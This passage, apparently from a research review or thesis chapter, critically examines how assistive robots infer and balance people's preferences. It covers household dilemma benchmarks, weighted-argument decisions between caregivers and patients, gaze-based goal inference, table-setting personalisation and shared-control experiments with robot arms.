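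Patel and Chernova's simulation also tests only the effort half of their formula, because the simulated people's goals hardly change and ΔV stays close to zero. Every move counts as the same amount of effort, so a robot that makes the morning coffee always gets credit for saving work, even if making coffee is the part of the morning the person enjoys.

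## Tests on household scenes in which people's wishes conflict

In Patel and Chernova's simulations, the robot had to guess what one person wanted. In a shared home, the right action can be unclear even after everyone has said what they want. To study such cases, researchers give a model a description or picture of a household scene and ask what the robot should do. These tests are easy enough to run that they can cover thousands of situations. But someone has to decide which answers count as right, and the people in the scene may disagree about that.

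### Unclear instructions and conflicting ones

When one person gives an unclear instruction, the robot can ask what they mean. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) presents a method for deciding when to ask. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and its answers yield probabilities that the instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. The robot then carries out the instruction, asks a question or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected loss.

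Derner's table assigns a penalty of 5 for carrying out an ambiguous instruction and 1 for asking about a clear one. If an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise ambiguous, the average penalty is 5(1 − p) for executing it and p for asking, so the robot should execute it only if p is above 5/6. If the instruction might instead be unsafe, the penalty for executing it could be 20, and the threshold rises to 18/19. On household instructions, this rule had an average penalty of 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods.

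None of the four categories covers a clear and harmless instruction that somebody else objects to. If the diner says "give me the last piece of melon", the robot doesn't need to ask her what she means. Derner counts an instruction from an unauthorised person as unsafe, so the rule could also deal with her friend's request, but only after someone has decided whether the friend may give the robot orders.

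Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LUDIUS*, tested the same models on ambiguous instructions and on conflicting wishes. Each model controlled a robot in simulated homes, where it saw pictures of the rooms and heard residents who reacted to its actions. In three of these homes, the best models from six developers passed about 88% of the episodes with ambiguous instructions. Negotiation was among their three weakest skills, which had average pass rates between 63% and 68%. Every model also did worst in a separate set of 100 episodes about managing several people. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 77% of these, compared with 83.5% of all 750 episodes.

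A robot given an ambiguous instruction passes if it asks what the person meant and acts on the answer, or if it makes one easily reversed attempt and corrects it when told. When two residents want incompatible things, the robot fails if it just carries out one request. It has to name the person affected and propose a compromise, suggest taking turns or refuse. For example, suppose a resident with a cold has asked for the living room air conditioning to stay off, and another resident now asks the robot to turn it on. A good reply is to offer to cool the second resident's own room instead.

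In another episode, Margaret asks the robot to leave an open notebook where it is, and Arthur then asks the robot to hand it to him so he can check a departure time. The robot passes the test only if the notebook stays in place and the robot offers Arthur an alternative, such as reading it there. Margaret's request takes priority because Kim and colleagues designed each episode to have one appropriate outcome. A robot that judged Arthur's need more urgent and gave him the notebook would fail, though some couples might prefer that.

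Some conflicts disappear once the robot knows what each person believes. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a resident buys a blue umbrella like her housemate's, and the housemate, who hasn't seen the new one, picks it up by mistake. Both seem to want the same umbrella, but the robot only has to point out which is whose. The six models passed 87% of the episodes that only required them to remember and apply personal facts, but 66% of those that required them to track what people knew or believed, so better memory alone would not be enough.

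Other obstacles involve no conflict between people's wishes. A robot may be unable to continue because the cup it needs is missing, someone is standing in the doorway, the dishwasher is full or a child interrupts with a question. The robot then needs to know how its owner would want it to respond, and her earlier choices may show that. Kim and colleagues count some of these cases, such as the blocked doorway, as negotiation, so their negotiation score covers more than disagreements between residents.

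### Competing values in a picture

*ROBOT VALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses language models to write a much larger set of dilemmas. Each scene starts from the age, household, health and work of a respondent to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. Given these facts, a room and a time of day, a language model describes a moment when a household robot has to choose what to do next. A model then proposes 17 actions, each favouring a different value, such as privacy, safety or honesty. Models also write how each affected person would react to each action, and use those reactions to label the value that the action serves. An image generator then draws the scene from the robot's viewpoint.

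Of 16,000 attempted scenes, 8,707 passed automatic checks and one researcher's inspection of the pictures, with about seven actions left per scene. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot could dry the floor before someone slips or try to comfort her.

Han and colleagues tested ten vision-language models, which take images and text as input. They chose models used in robotics, most with two to eight billion parameters, and left out large general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the more capable models that Kim and colleagues tested.

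In the first task, each model chose the action it considered most appropriate, five times per scene with the options in a different order. Every choice counted as a win for the value of the chosen action over the values of the rejected ones. From these wins, Han and colleagues estimated a weight w for each value, using a formula in which value i beats value j with probability

w_i / (w_i + w_j).

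If safety had three times the weight of privacy, for example, a model would choose the safe action over the private one 75% of the time. Safety and fitting in with people's routines scored high across models, while privacy and the protection of sensitive information scored low. A robot that used one of these models would start with that model's priorities before anyone in the home had expressed their own.

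The second task told the models which value to put first. When a model's usual choice already served that value, the model picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. When it didn't, the model did so only 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for picking at random. A model can do worse than chance here because its usual choice is always wrong. Failure to recognise which value an action served explained only part of the problem, because even when the models identified the value correctly, they chose a suitable action only 16% to 29% of the time.

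A resident could tell her robot that privacy comes first, and the robot might still do what it would have done without that instruction. Training can largely correct this. After Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on 70% of the scenes, its accuracy in these difficult cases rose from 18% to 78% on scenes not used in training.

The scenes contain fewer conflicts between people than one might expect. About 61% of the pictures show one person and 37% show two or more. Someone out of view may also have a stake, but in many scenes the competing values could all matter to the same person. For example, the woman in the hallway may want comfort, a dry floor or to be left alone. The ambiguity is about what she prefers, and a robot in her home could ask her. In the test, asking is at most one of the listed actions, and the model never receives an answer.

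The instructions for writing the scenes also limited the role of hidden preferences. Reasonable observers had to be able to disagree about the right action, and the dilemma had to be visible in a single picture. A private memory or an earlier agreement could not be the only thing that made the choice hard. These rules make the scenes easier to judge, but they leave out much of what makes real households difficult. For example, two people may disagree about a closed door because of a promise one of them made last week.

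### A caregiver and a patient disagree about a test

The earlier example of a therapist and a tired patient left open whose wish the robot should follow. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) proposes deciding by comparing people's reasons. In its example, a robot gives an older patient balance and walking tests to measure frailty, and the caregiver and patient disagree about whether to repeat a test that goes wrong. The robot has information about what each of them wants and why, along with its own observations.

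Each reason has a base score between 0 and 1. A reason can support or attack an option, or support or attack another reason. To find the strength of an option with base score b, the robot adds up the strengths of the reasons that support it and subtracts those that attack it. If the result is E, then

strength = b + (1 − b) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive, and

strength = b − b × E² / (1 + E²) otherwise.

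The same formula gives the strength of a reason that other reasons support or attack. The robot chooses the stronger option. If there is a tie, it can ask the people for more information.

Suppose the caregiver wants to repeat any test that goes wrong, for two reasons: the robot sometimes measures badly, and patients deserve a second chance. The patient doesn't want to repeat anything because she is short of time. With every base score at 0.5, E for repeating is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. Repeating has a strength of 0.6 and not repeating has 0.4, so the robot plans to repeat.

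The patient then loses her balance while standing with her feet together. The robot adds a new reason, that she may be at risk of falling, which attacks repeating. The loss of balance supports this reason and raises its strength from 0.5 to 0.6. E for repeating is now 1 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which gives strengths of 0.495 for repeating and 0.505 for not repeating. The robot decides not to repeat the tests that follow.

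This narrow result depends heavily on the weights. If the caregiver's two reasons had base scores of 0.6 instead of 0.5, E would be +0.1 and the robot would repeat the tests despite the danger. It would also repeat them if all scores stayed at 0.5 but the patient had objected without giving a reason. E would then be 0.4 and repeating would have a strength of about 0.57. By this arithmetic, a sign that the patient might fall stops the tests only if she is also in a hurry.

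The robot's decision also depends on how the reasons connect. If the patient adds, before losing her balance, that she has another appointment soon, Civit and colleagues' scheme only strengthens her claim to be short of time, from 0.5 to 0.6, and the robot still plans to repeat. If she says instead that she feels unwell, that is a separate reason against repeating, and the two options tie. The appointment would count as much as feeling unwell if a designer attached it directly to the decision.

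Civit and colleagues also computed the decision for every combination of active and inactive reasons, with all base scores at 0.5.

| Who wants to repeat the test | Combinations | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, against the caregiver's wish | 128 | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| Caregiver, against the patient's wish | 262,144 | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |

These percentages count combinations of reasons, and real patients won't be spread evenly across them. For example, 120 of the 128 combinations in the first row include a risk of falling, and a patient who wants another try never gets one outright in any of those 120. She can point out that someone is there to watch for falls, but that only weakens the risk argument. At best she reaches a tie, when there is a single sign of risk and the caregiver gives no reason against repeating. Civit and colleagues regard this bias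 against repeating as a safety feature, but it also means that the designer's choice of reasons and weights can decide the outcome regardless of what the patient says.

Changing the weights doesn't avoid this problem. A caregiver's medical reasons may be better informed, so a designer could give them higher base scores. Civit and colleagues warn that this could systematically favour caregivers at the expense of patients' autonomy. The method makes such a bias visible, since anyone can inspect the weights, change one and recompute the decision. But no experiment could reveal the correct weight for being short of time.

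### Who makes the decision

The table compares how these four approaches treat unclear wishes and conflicting ones.

| Approach | What may still be unclear about people's wishes | What settles a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Derner | What the speaker means | A prior rule about who may give orders |
| Kim and colleagues | What each resident means, knows and wants | A proposal to the residents, judged by the designers' criteria |
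| Han and colleagues | What the people in the picture would prefer | The value that the prompt puts first |
| Civit and colleagues | Little, since both people have given their preferences and reasons | The weights and links between reasons |

Only the first two approaches let the robot clear up an ambiguity by asking what someone wants and acting on the answer. Han and colleagues' models choose without finding out what people want. Civit and colleagues' method starts after most of the uncertainty about the two people has been resolved, and it decides between them using a rule that someone else has chosen.

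A simpler rule is to rank the people. One test in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), which concerns software assistants, instructs the model to obey whichever user has more authority. In a care home, this could mean that staff always overrule residents. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) recommends a less one-sided approach when a resident wants to go back alone and that may be unsafe. The robot can negotiate with her, but it should accept her decision and then notify staff, who can step in if necessary.

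None of these approaches covers much of the physical side of assistance, such as whether a feeding robot that has fairly decided who gets the melon can feed that person without jabbing them with the fork. Han and colleagues' models pick a sentence from a list. In Kim and colleagues' simulator, "hand over the cup" is a single command that succeeds or fails, so tea never spills and the robot's arm never moves too close to someone's face.

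The consequences of the robot's actions also mostly end with the scene. Before each of Kim and colleagues' episodes, the model receives a history in which the robot has always behaved correctly. So if the robot reveals Margaret's secret in one episode, she trusts it just as much in the next. This makes the models easier to compare, but the tests don't show how one badly handled conflict could make the next one worse.

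Another limitation is that the reactions in Han and colleagues' scenes come from language models, not from the survey respondents on whom the scenes are based. Human judges don't fully solve this, since they don't live in the home either. *RobotEQ* (2026), which tests whether models can tell proper from improper robot behaviour in pictured scenes, cautions that its results may reflect its annotators' own judgements.

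Civit and colleagues developed their list of reasons with health professionals and care recipients, but they worked through the disagreement only on paper. Real users might learn that they can change the robot's decision by adding a reason or claiming that something matters a great deal. They would then have the same motive to mislead it as people in a multi-principal assistance game. Civit and colleagues suggest a safeguard to detect such manipulation, but it could flag a patient who suddenly says she feels unwell and is telling the truth.

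## Recordings of natural behaviour

The patient in Civit and colleagues' example tells the robot what she wants and why. People also reveal their goals before anyone asks. A diner may look at the melon before she steers towards it, and someone who moves a plate from the top rack to the bottom shows where she wants it. Recordings capture such behaviour from real people, but how useful they are to a robot depends on whether a glance or a push means the same thing across people.

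### Judgements outside the task and behaviour during it

Newman distinguishes ex situ information, which people give outside the task, from in situ information, which they give while doing it. In a typical ex situ method, researchers show people two routes that a self-driving car could take, ask which they would prefer, and pool the answers to train a model of preferences. In situ information includes joystick commands, glances and corrections. Newman objects that ex situ answers take effort to collect, may not match what people prefer once they are acting, and miss preferences that change during the task.

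Natural behaviour isn't always the better guide to a person's goals, though, since tiredness or a slipping hand can distort it. It takes no extra effort from the person, but the robot has to work out what it means, whereas the answer to a clear question needs little interpretation.

### Spearing marshmallows with a robot arm

In *HARMONIC*, Newman, Aronson and colleagues (2018) recorded 24 people using a robot arm in a simple version of assisted eating. Participants said which of three marshmallows on a plate they wanted, then steered a fork above it. The arm could move in six ways but the joystick had only two axes, so they pressed a button to switch between three pairs of movements. When the fork was in place, they held the button down, and the arm speared the marshmallow and brought it towards their mouth.

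Everyone did this five times at each of four levels of assistance, for a total of 480 trials and about five hours of data. The arm's motion was

(1 − γ)u + γa,

where u is the person's command and a is the robot's own command, based on its belief about the goal. The four values of γ were 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. At 0 the person had full control. At 0.33 the person's command counted twice as much as the robot's, and at 1 the robot did all the steering and used the joystick only to infer the goal.

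Cameras tracked both eyes 120 times a second and filmed the scene from the participant's viewpoint and from outside. The dataset also contains the joystick commands, the robot arm's position and the electrical activity of the participant's forearm muscles, although the muscle sensor worked in only about a fifth of the trials. All the participants were new to the task, and 17 of them were between 18 and 24. Newman and colleagues don't report whether any had a motor impairment, so the recordings may not represent the people who most need such a robot.

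### What a glance reveals

When people reach for something with their own hand, they usually look at it before they touch it. Newman cites a typical lead of about 600 milliseconds and says people often look at the next object before their hand has reached the current one. The lead varies with the situation. In *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks*, people making tea looked at an object 180 milliseconds before touching it on average, but only 80 milliseconds before when they were under a high mental load. A diner telling a story might therefore give her robot less warning than someone in a quiet laboratory.

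People steering a robot also have to watch it. In *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation*, Aronson, Almutlak and Admoni analysed 64 HARMONIC trials in which people succeeded without assistance. They counted about 60 fixations (periods when the eyes rest on one thing) per trial, but only 16% were on a marshmallow. Many of the others were on the fork or the arm. In six trials, the person never looked directly at any of the three marshmallows.

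They compared three ways of guessing the goal. The first applied the noisily rational model to the joystick commands. The second counted the fixations on each marshmallow and made each goal's probability proportional to e raised to that count. Three fixations on one marshmallow, one on another and none on the third would give the first a probability of 0.84. The third used hidden Markov models, which learn typical sequences, to account for the order of fixations, including those on the robot.

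The joystick method picked the right marshmallow in 53% of trials, the counting method in 58% and the sequence method in 67%. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. When Aronson and colleagues tested the sequence method on people who were not in its training data, its accuracy fell to 59%. That is 38 correct guesses in 64 trials, compared with 34 for the joystick method. The gap is too small to show that gaze is better for a new user. The analysis also leaves out the trials in which people failed, where a robot's help would matter most.

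Gaze has a clearer advantage in timing. Participants spent roughly the first half of a trial turning the fork into position, and this movement looked much the same whichever marshmallow they wanted. The sequence method typically reached its final, correct prediction 9% of the way through a trial, compared with 45% for the joystick, although the joystick figure comes from only nine trials.

However, even when the sequence method was wrong, it often gave its prediction a probability close to one. When someone didn't look at any of the marshmallows, the counting method gave each a probability of one third, while the sequence method still strongly favoured one and performed badly. In those cases, a robot would have done better to treat the person's goal as unknown than to act on the sequence method's prediction.

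Gaze and joystick commands did not tend to fail on the same trials. If their errors are independent, at least one would be right about 85% of the time, although a robot wouldn't always know which to trust. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) updates a single belief from both signals, ignoring the rapid jumps between fixations, when people take in little visual information. Even a perfect eye tracker wouldn't fully resolve the ambiguity, because people look at obstacles as well as goals. A diner who keeps glancing at her water glass may want a drink or may be trying not to knock it over.

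### Does each person need a separate model?

Newman used the unassisted HARMONIC trials to study how eye and hand movements fit together. One set of models classified basic eye movements: fixations, jumps between them, and smooth tracking of a moving object. Another classified five longer patterns that combine gaze and joystick:

- Exploration: the eyes move around while the joystick is still.
- Pursuit: the eyes follow the moving arm.
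- Correction: the eyes jump between the arm and another part of the scene while the arm moves.
- Mode switch: the person presses the button to control different movements.
- Toggle: the person taps the joystick in short bursts.

For the five patterns, the best model using gaze alone was right 56% of the time, compared with 24% for always guessing the most common pattern. The best joystick model reached 69.3% and the best combined model 70.0%, so adding gaze to joystick data gained less than one percentage point. For the basic eye movements, gaze alone did best, at 71%. Combining signals helped more clearly in artificial data that Newman generated to imitate the task.

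None of these models predicts which marshmallow the person wants, so a robot could recognise every exploration and correction in HARMONIC and still bring the wrong one. *I See What You Want* (2026) makes the general point that the same action can serve different goals. Its system predicts the action and the goal together, but in a form that lets researchers score each separately.

Newman then trained the models on all but one participant and tested them on the person left out, repeating this for each participant.

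| What the model classified | Accuracy in the original test | Average for a person left out | Lowest and highest person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic eye movements, 19 people | 70.8% | 69.2% | 53.1% and 81.8% |
| Gaze and joystick patterns, 8 people | 70.0% | 59.5% | 46.4% and 70.1% |

Newman concludes that people differ in the longer patterns but not in basic eye movements, because average accuracy fell much only for the patterns. But accuracy varied between people at least as much for the eye movements as for the patterns, even among the eight people who appear in both rows. So a wide spread alone doesn't show that the longer patterns are personal, since some people may be harder to track or classify.

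The drop of about ten points is better evidence, and it fits the drop that Aronson and colleagues found for new people. It suggests that a model trained on other people will work less well for a new user. But it comes from eight people and hand-labelled patterns. Newman also didn't test whether giving the model some of the new person's data would restore its accuracy.

The chapter's title goes further, calling the results evidence that value alignment requires "continual personalization". Robots would need continual updates if people's behaviour changed over time, but each participant came for one 90-minute session, and the analysis doesn't compare earlier trials with later ones. The results are equally compatible with a robot that needs ten minutes of calibration when it arrives and none afterwards. To tell which is true, researchers would have to record the same people over weeks and check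 whether a model fitted to the first day becomes less accurate. BLR-HAC, Newman's method for learning from corrections, can follow a changing preference, but that change was simulated.

### Setting a table to someone else's taste

Unlike picking the right marshmallow, setting a table has many right answers. For *DegustaBot*, Newman, Gupta and colleagues (2024) asked 199 people in the United States to set five tables each on a computer, which produced 995 arrangements. Participants chose from pictures of plates, cups, forks, knives and spoons, 25 of each, then dragged and rotated at least three items into place. This is closer to natural behaviour than choosing between two finished tables, but participants were not setting the tables for a real meal.

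The task was to predict a person's fifth table setting from the other four. Newman and colleagues measured position error by sliding and rotating the whole predicted arrangement to fit the real one as closely as possible, then taking the root mean square of the remaining distances between matching items. A prediction that is correct except for being too far to the left therefore has an error of zero. If the fork and knife are each 0.05 too far from the plate between them, the error is about 0.04, where the picture of the table is roughly 1 unit wide.

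The table below, from Newman's thesis, shows how often different methods came within a given distance of the real arrangement.

| Method | Within 0.01 | Within 0.05 | Within 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person restores their own table after a computer has disturbed it | 12.3% | 78.7% | 92.0% |
| Copying the layout of one of the person's other tables | 5.9% | 58.6% | 74.5% |
| The best of the tested AI methods | 4.1% | 48.3% | 66.6% |
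| Another person, given the same four examples | 1.0% | 43.2% | 66.9% |

The AI method did about as well as another person, but copying an earlier table layout worked better than either. Even the people who had set the tables rarely restored them to within 0.01. Such a preference seems to cover a range of acceptable layouts, so a robot that aims for one exact layout is aiming for more precision than its owner does.

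Choosing the right objects was much harder. With no examples, one version of the system picked exactly the right item 3.7% of the time, about as often as random choice among 25 items would. Two examples raised this to 9.0%, and four gave 8.9%. The extra examples may not have helped because someone who used a blue plate on four tables may well want a different one on the fifth.

To find out how much error people tolerate, Newman and colleagues had participants rate their own table, then rate it again after a computer had moved and rotated the items at random. The researchers counted the new version as acceptable if the rating fell by less than a fifth of the scale. In the thesis, 71% of people accepted random errors below 0.01, 30% accepted those below 0.05 and 17% those below 0.10. But for what Newman calls structured errors, 99%, 97% and 97% accepted them at the same thresholds.

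Random errors probably bother people more because they break the relations between items, for example by leaving a fork crooked or a cup on top of a knife. An equally large error that keeps the fork parallel to the knife can still look deliberate. The thesis doesn't explain exactly how the structured errors arose. If participants had just made these errors themselves while trying to restore their tables, that may be why they accepted them.

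Distance is a poor measure of whether someone will like a table, since an error of up to 0.10 was acceptable to 17% of people in one condition and 97% in the other. The 2024 paper estimated that at least a fifth of people would accept half of its system's tables, but based the estimate on random errors. Participants never rated the system's own tables, although that would have tested acceptance more directly.

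The AI methods used models such as GPT-4o, which are now well out of date, so their scores don't show what a current model could do. More recently, *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposed four reasons behind people's arrangements: spatial practicality, habitual convenience, semantic coherence (keeping related things together) and commonsense appropriateness. A photograph of a mug beside a kettle doesn't show whether the mug is there because it is handy or because mugs and kettles belong together, but the reason could affect where the mug should go once the owner buys a coffee machine.

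*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) adds the option of not placing an object, which DegustaBot's task didn't include. Its system uses a small model of the user's preferences and consults a language model when the small one is uncertain. A language model also generated the benchmark, so good results on it would still need checking against arrangements people made themselves.

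### When the robot responds

Like a recording of a household made before its robot arrives, HARMONIC can't show how people would react to a new method. If the method would have moved the arm left three seconds into a recorded trial, the data don't show whether the person would have let go of the joystick, pushed back or changed their mind. The assisted trials show reactions only to three fixed settings.

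People change how they steer when a robot helps. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024), 24 people played a game in which they steered a ball into moving bubbles. Without assistance, they changed direction often to aim at particular bubbles. When the computer shared the steering, many headed for a cluster and left the fine aiming to the computer. When it had full control and used their key presses only to guess the target, some pressed keys at random. A robot using a model learned from unassisted play would try to infer goals from those random presses.

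In a second experiment, 30 people tried to pick up a cup with a robot arm while the "assistance" pulled it towards points where there was no cup. They still succeeded in 35% of their first four attempts, and did better with practice. Some began by moving the joystick to see how the arm would respond. A robot that treats every push as a step towards a goal would count these movements as evidence about what the person wants.

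Recordings of human helpers show how the helper and the person being helped respond to each other. For *DYAD*, Ajikumar, Qorbani and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 sessions in which a trained helper assisted people assembling a gearbox. The dataset links 611 requests for help to what the helper said or did and to the outcome. But the helper's policy was to offer guidance first, so the recordings can't show how the same people would have reacted to a helper who simply took over.

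A live test can produce different results from replaying recorded data. Aronson and Admoni (2022), in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, built a robot that used gaze to infer people's goals while they steered it. Gaze had done better than the joystick on the HARMONIC recordings, but assistance based on gaze alone performed poorly. Combining the two improved the assistance.

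## Laboratory experiments on sharing control of a robot arm

Researchers usually have each participant try several versions of the robot to see how people respond to a new kind of help. The experiments are short, and researchers often decide which object the participant should reach for, so the results are better evidence of how people steer the arm than of what they prefer.

### Why joystick commands are hard to interpret

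A seven-joint arm can usually bring a fork to the same position and angle in many postures, but a two-axis joystick controls only two of the fork's six movements at a time. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) used three joystick modes for a feeding experiment, as in the HARMONIC recordings.

A diner who wants the fork to go left and down may have to move it in one direction first, and her choice may depend only on which mode the joystick is already in. Turning the fork and bringing it near the food gives the robot little information about the goal, and it was also the slowest part of the feeding task. Javdani and colleagues cite interviews in which owners of assistive arms said they generally don't try to eat with them because it takes too much effort.

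### Helping with one goal or with several

One solution is for the robot to hold back until it is fairly sure of the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa's policy blending, which they published in 2013, works this way. The robot infers the most likely goal, computes its own command for reaching it, and mixes that command with the person's. In the version that Javdani and colleagues tested, the robot's share depends on a confidence of

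max(0, 1 − d/D),

where d is the distance to the nearest target and D is a cut-off. If D is 20 cm, the robot gives no help at 30 cm, and its confidence at 5 cm is 0.75. By then the person has done most of the work. Mixing can also turn two good commands into a bad one. If the diner steers left around a water glass and the robot steers right around it, the average of the two may go straight into the glass.

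In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) instead had the robot help before it had identified the user's goal. Hindsight optimization, also called QMDP, scores each movement by averaging its value across the possible goals, weighted by the probability the robot assigns to each goal.

Suppose the melon is 40 cm ahead of the fork and 30 cm to the left, and the bread is 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right. Each is 50 cm away, so a robot heading for the melon would move forward at 80% of full speed and left at 60%. With a belief of 0.5 in each goal, the sideways movements cancel and the robot goes straight ahead at 80% of full speed. If a push to the left raises its belief in the melon to 0.8, it also moves left at 36% of full speed (0.8 × 60% − 0.2 × 60%). It can start turning the fork downwards at once because both goals require that.

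The arm carries out the person's command and the robot's together. If the robot inferred the goal from the arm's path, it would count its own movement towards the melon as evidence that the diner wanted melon. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by updating the robot's belief about the goal from joystick commands alone. But their model assumes that people steer as if the robot were not helping.

### Faster help that people did not always prefer

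In the 2015 experiment, ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. They finished faster and moved the joystick less with hindsight optimization, but they felt more in control with blending and tended to prefer it. The average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), though this was not significantly different from the neutral 4. One participant disliked feeling that the faster robot "has a mind of its own". People who preferred hindsight optimization often let the robot do most of the work, while those who preferred blending often resisted it.

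The later feeding experiment by Javdani and colleagues had a different outcome. Twenty-three able-bodied people positioned a fork above one of three bites of food, five times with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and a fully automatic robot that chose the bite itself. Hindsight optimization succeeded more often than blending and took less time, and participants liked it more. Eight of the 22 people in the analysis never switched modes while using hindsight optimization.

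Blending did poorly because 69% of the time, the robot's confidence about the goal was too low for it to help. On average, its confidence first became high enough after 29 seconds. By then, people had already done the difficult turning, and the robot helped them line up the fork, which they could do well themselves.

Participants felt less in control with each increase in automation. The fully automatic robot was the fastest, but people tended to prefer steering the arm themselves, and many complained that they couldn't choose their bite. So people seem willing to let the robot take over a hard part of the movement, but not to let it choose the goal. The comparison between the two experiments is only suggestive, since they also used different controls and participants.

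Hindsight optimization worked poorly at the end of the task if the camera's estimate of a bite's position was slightly off. The robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it.

### Showing the guess through motion

In these experiments, watching the arm was the only way people could find out what the robot had inferred. Moving straight ahead is useful when the robot is unsure between melon and bread, but it doesn't show the diner which one the robot favours. Liu and colleagues had their robot choose legible movements, which approach its inferred goal while also distinguishing that goal from the most similar alternative.

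They first tested this in a simulation, in which 20 people steered a dot towards one of two targets that lay in nearly the same direction. Halfway through, the program paused and asked participants whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred.

| | Standard help | Moderate legibility | Strong legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt that the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
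| Correctly named the target the robot had inferred | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Average rating for intuitiveness, out of 10 | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Average rating for collaboration, out of 10 | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With standard help, participants identified the target little better than chance. Strongly legible motion was more intuitive than moderately legible motion, but it didn't improve collaboration, and some participants found the robot too assertive.

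Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With legible motion, their joystick input, averaged over time, fell by 27%. The task took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, because the robot left the shortest path to make its goal clear. Total input fell by less, about 18%, because the trials were longer.

These savings depend on the robot heading for the correct box, especially when a participant lets go of the joystick and the robot takes over completely. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong target. A clear movement towards the bread might alert the diner to the mistake early, but she could still struggle to correct it, because near the target a fully confident robot gives her command only a fifth of the weight. The experiments also didn't include one target directly behind another, the layout in which legible motion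 may be hardest to produce.

### Showing it on a screen or in words

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) tested more explicit signals on 25 people from a university campus. Participants used a game controller to steer a seven-joint arm in two tasks. They put bottles and condiments on shelves, and they sorted three items from a cluttered table into recycling bins.

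Each person tried direct control, shared autonomy without feedback, and shared autonomy with each of four kinds of feedback. Visual feedback on a tablet showed either a box around the object the robot had inferred, or boxes around all candidates with a confidence score for each. Spoken feedback either named the inferred object whenever the inference changed, or read out every candidate with a confidence above 40%. The inference and control methods stayed the same, so any difference in the robot's guesses must have come from how people steered.

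All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time in which the robot correctly inferred the person's assigned goal, and reduced the number of times it changed its guess. None did significantly better than the others on either measure, so people apparently needed to know only the robot's current best guess, not how it rated the alternatives.

The study by Belsare and colleagues is the best evidence here, though indirect, that people correct a robot sooner when they can see its guess. The researchers did not measure how long people took to correct a wrong guess. People may have corrected mistakes faster, or they may have steered more clearly from the start because they knew the robot could misread them. Either way, the robot spent less time pursuing the wrong object.

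Showing the robot's guess worked without changing how the robot interpreted commands. A robot that takes people's actions literally is still limited in how well it can infer their goals, but when it shows its guess, people can see when a more distinctive command, such as an early swerve around the bread, would be worthwhile.

The main drawback of the feedback was the attention it required. In the shelving task, 52% of participants liked the full set of boxes and scores best, and 24% preferred the single box. In the more cluttered sorting task, 16% preferred the full set and 48% the single box. One person said of the sorting task that they "did not even look at the labels or the numbers". Nobody chose the detailed spoken feedback for shelving, and only 8% chose it for sorting. Some people liked the brief spoken version because they could keep their eyes on the objects.

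Compared with shared autonomy without feedback, showing people the robot's guess significantly raised their trust only with the single box in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. The lack of a consistent increase may be reasonable, since a display that reveals a robot's mistakes gives people grounds to trust it less.

### Showing it through resistance when people change goals

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, changed how easily the arm moves in different directions. While the robot is unsure of the goal, the resistance to a movement is proportional to

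d₁ − d₂ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the person's command and the direction the robot favours, d₁ sets the average resistance, and d₂ grows with the robot's confidence. In the experiment, d₁ was 2. At half the confidence threshold, d₂ is then 1, so resistance is 1 in the robot's favoured direction, 2 sideways and 3 in the opposite direction. Above the threshold, the robot stops resisting and actively pulls the arm, most strongly when the person's command agrees with its own. A person using an ordinary game controller can't feel these forces but can see the arm become sluggish or quick.

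Twelve people, nine of them with a background in robotics, used the method to pick up stationery from a desk. In some trials they kept the same goal. In others, a sound cued them to switch partway through, or to switch and then return to the first object. The experiment is unusual because most shared-autonomy methods assume that the goal stays the same. However, the participants switched on cue, whereas an undecided diner might slow down or stop steering.

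Chen and colleagues measured disagreement between the person's commands and the robot's on a scale where 0 means the same direction, 1 a right angle and 2 opposite directions. Standard shared autonomy saved time compared with direct control but did not noticeably reduce disagreement, and it increased disagreement when people went back and forth. The guidance field reduced disagreement and saved more time, and ten of the twelve participants preferred it.

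Disagreement may have fallen because the robot recognised the new goal sooner, or only because people stopped resisting the robot. The difference matters little when goals are assigned, because participants know which item they have to pick up. But a diner who mildly prefers melon might settle for bread if the arm moves more easily towards it, which assistive value alignment is supposed to prevent. Some of the time saved may also have come from the method steering the arm away from postures in which it loses freedom of movement, which the comparison versions did not do.

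### When the true goal is not on the list

If a diner's goal is missing from the robot's list of goals, seeing the robot's guess doesn't help her, because she can at best make it switch from one wrong goal to another. The robot has to check whether any goal on its list fits.

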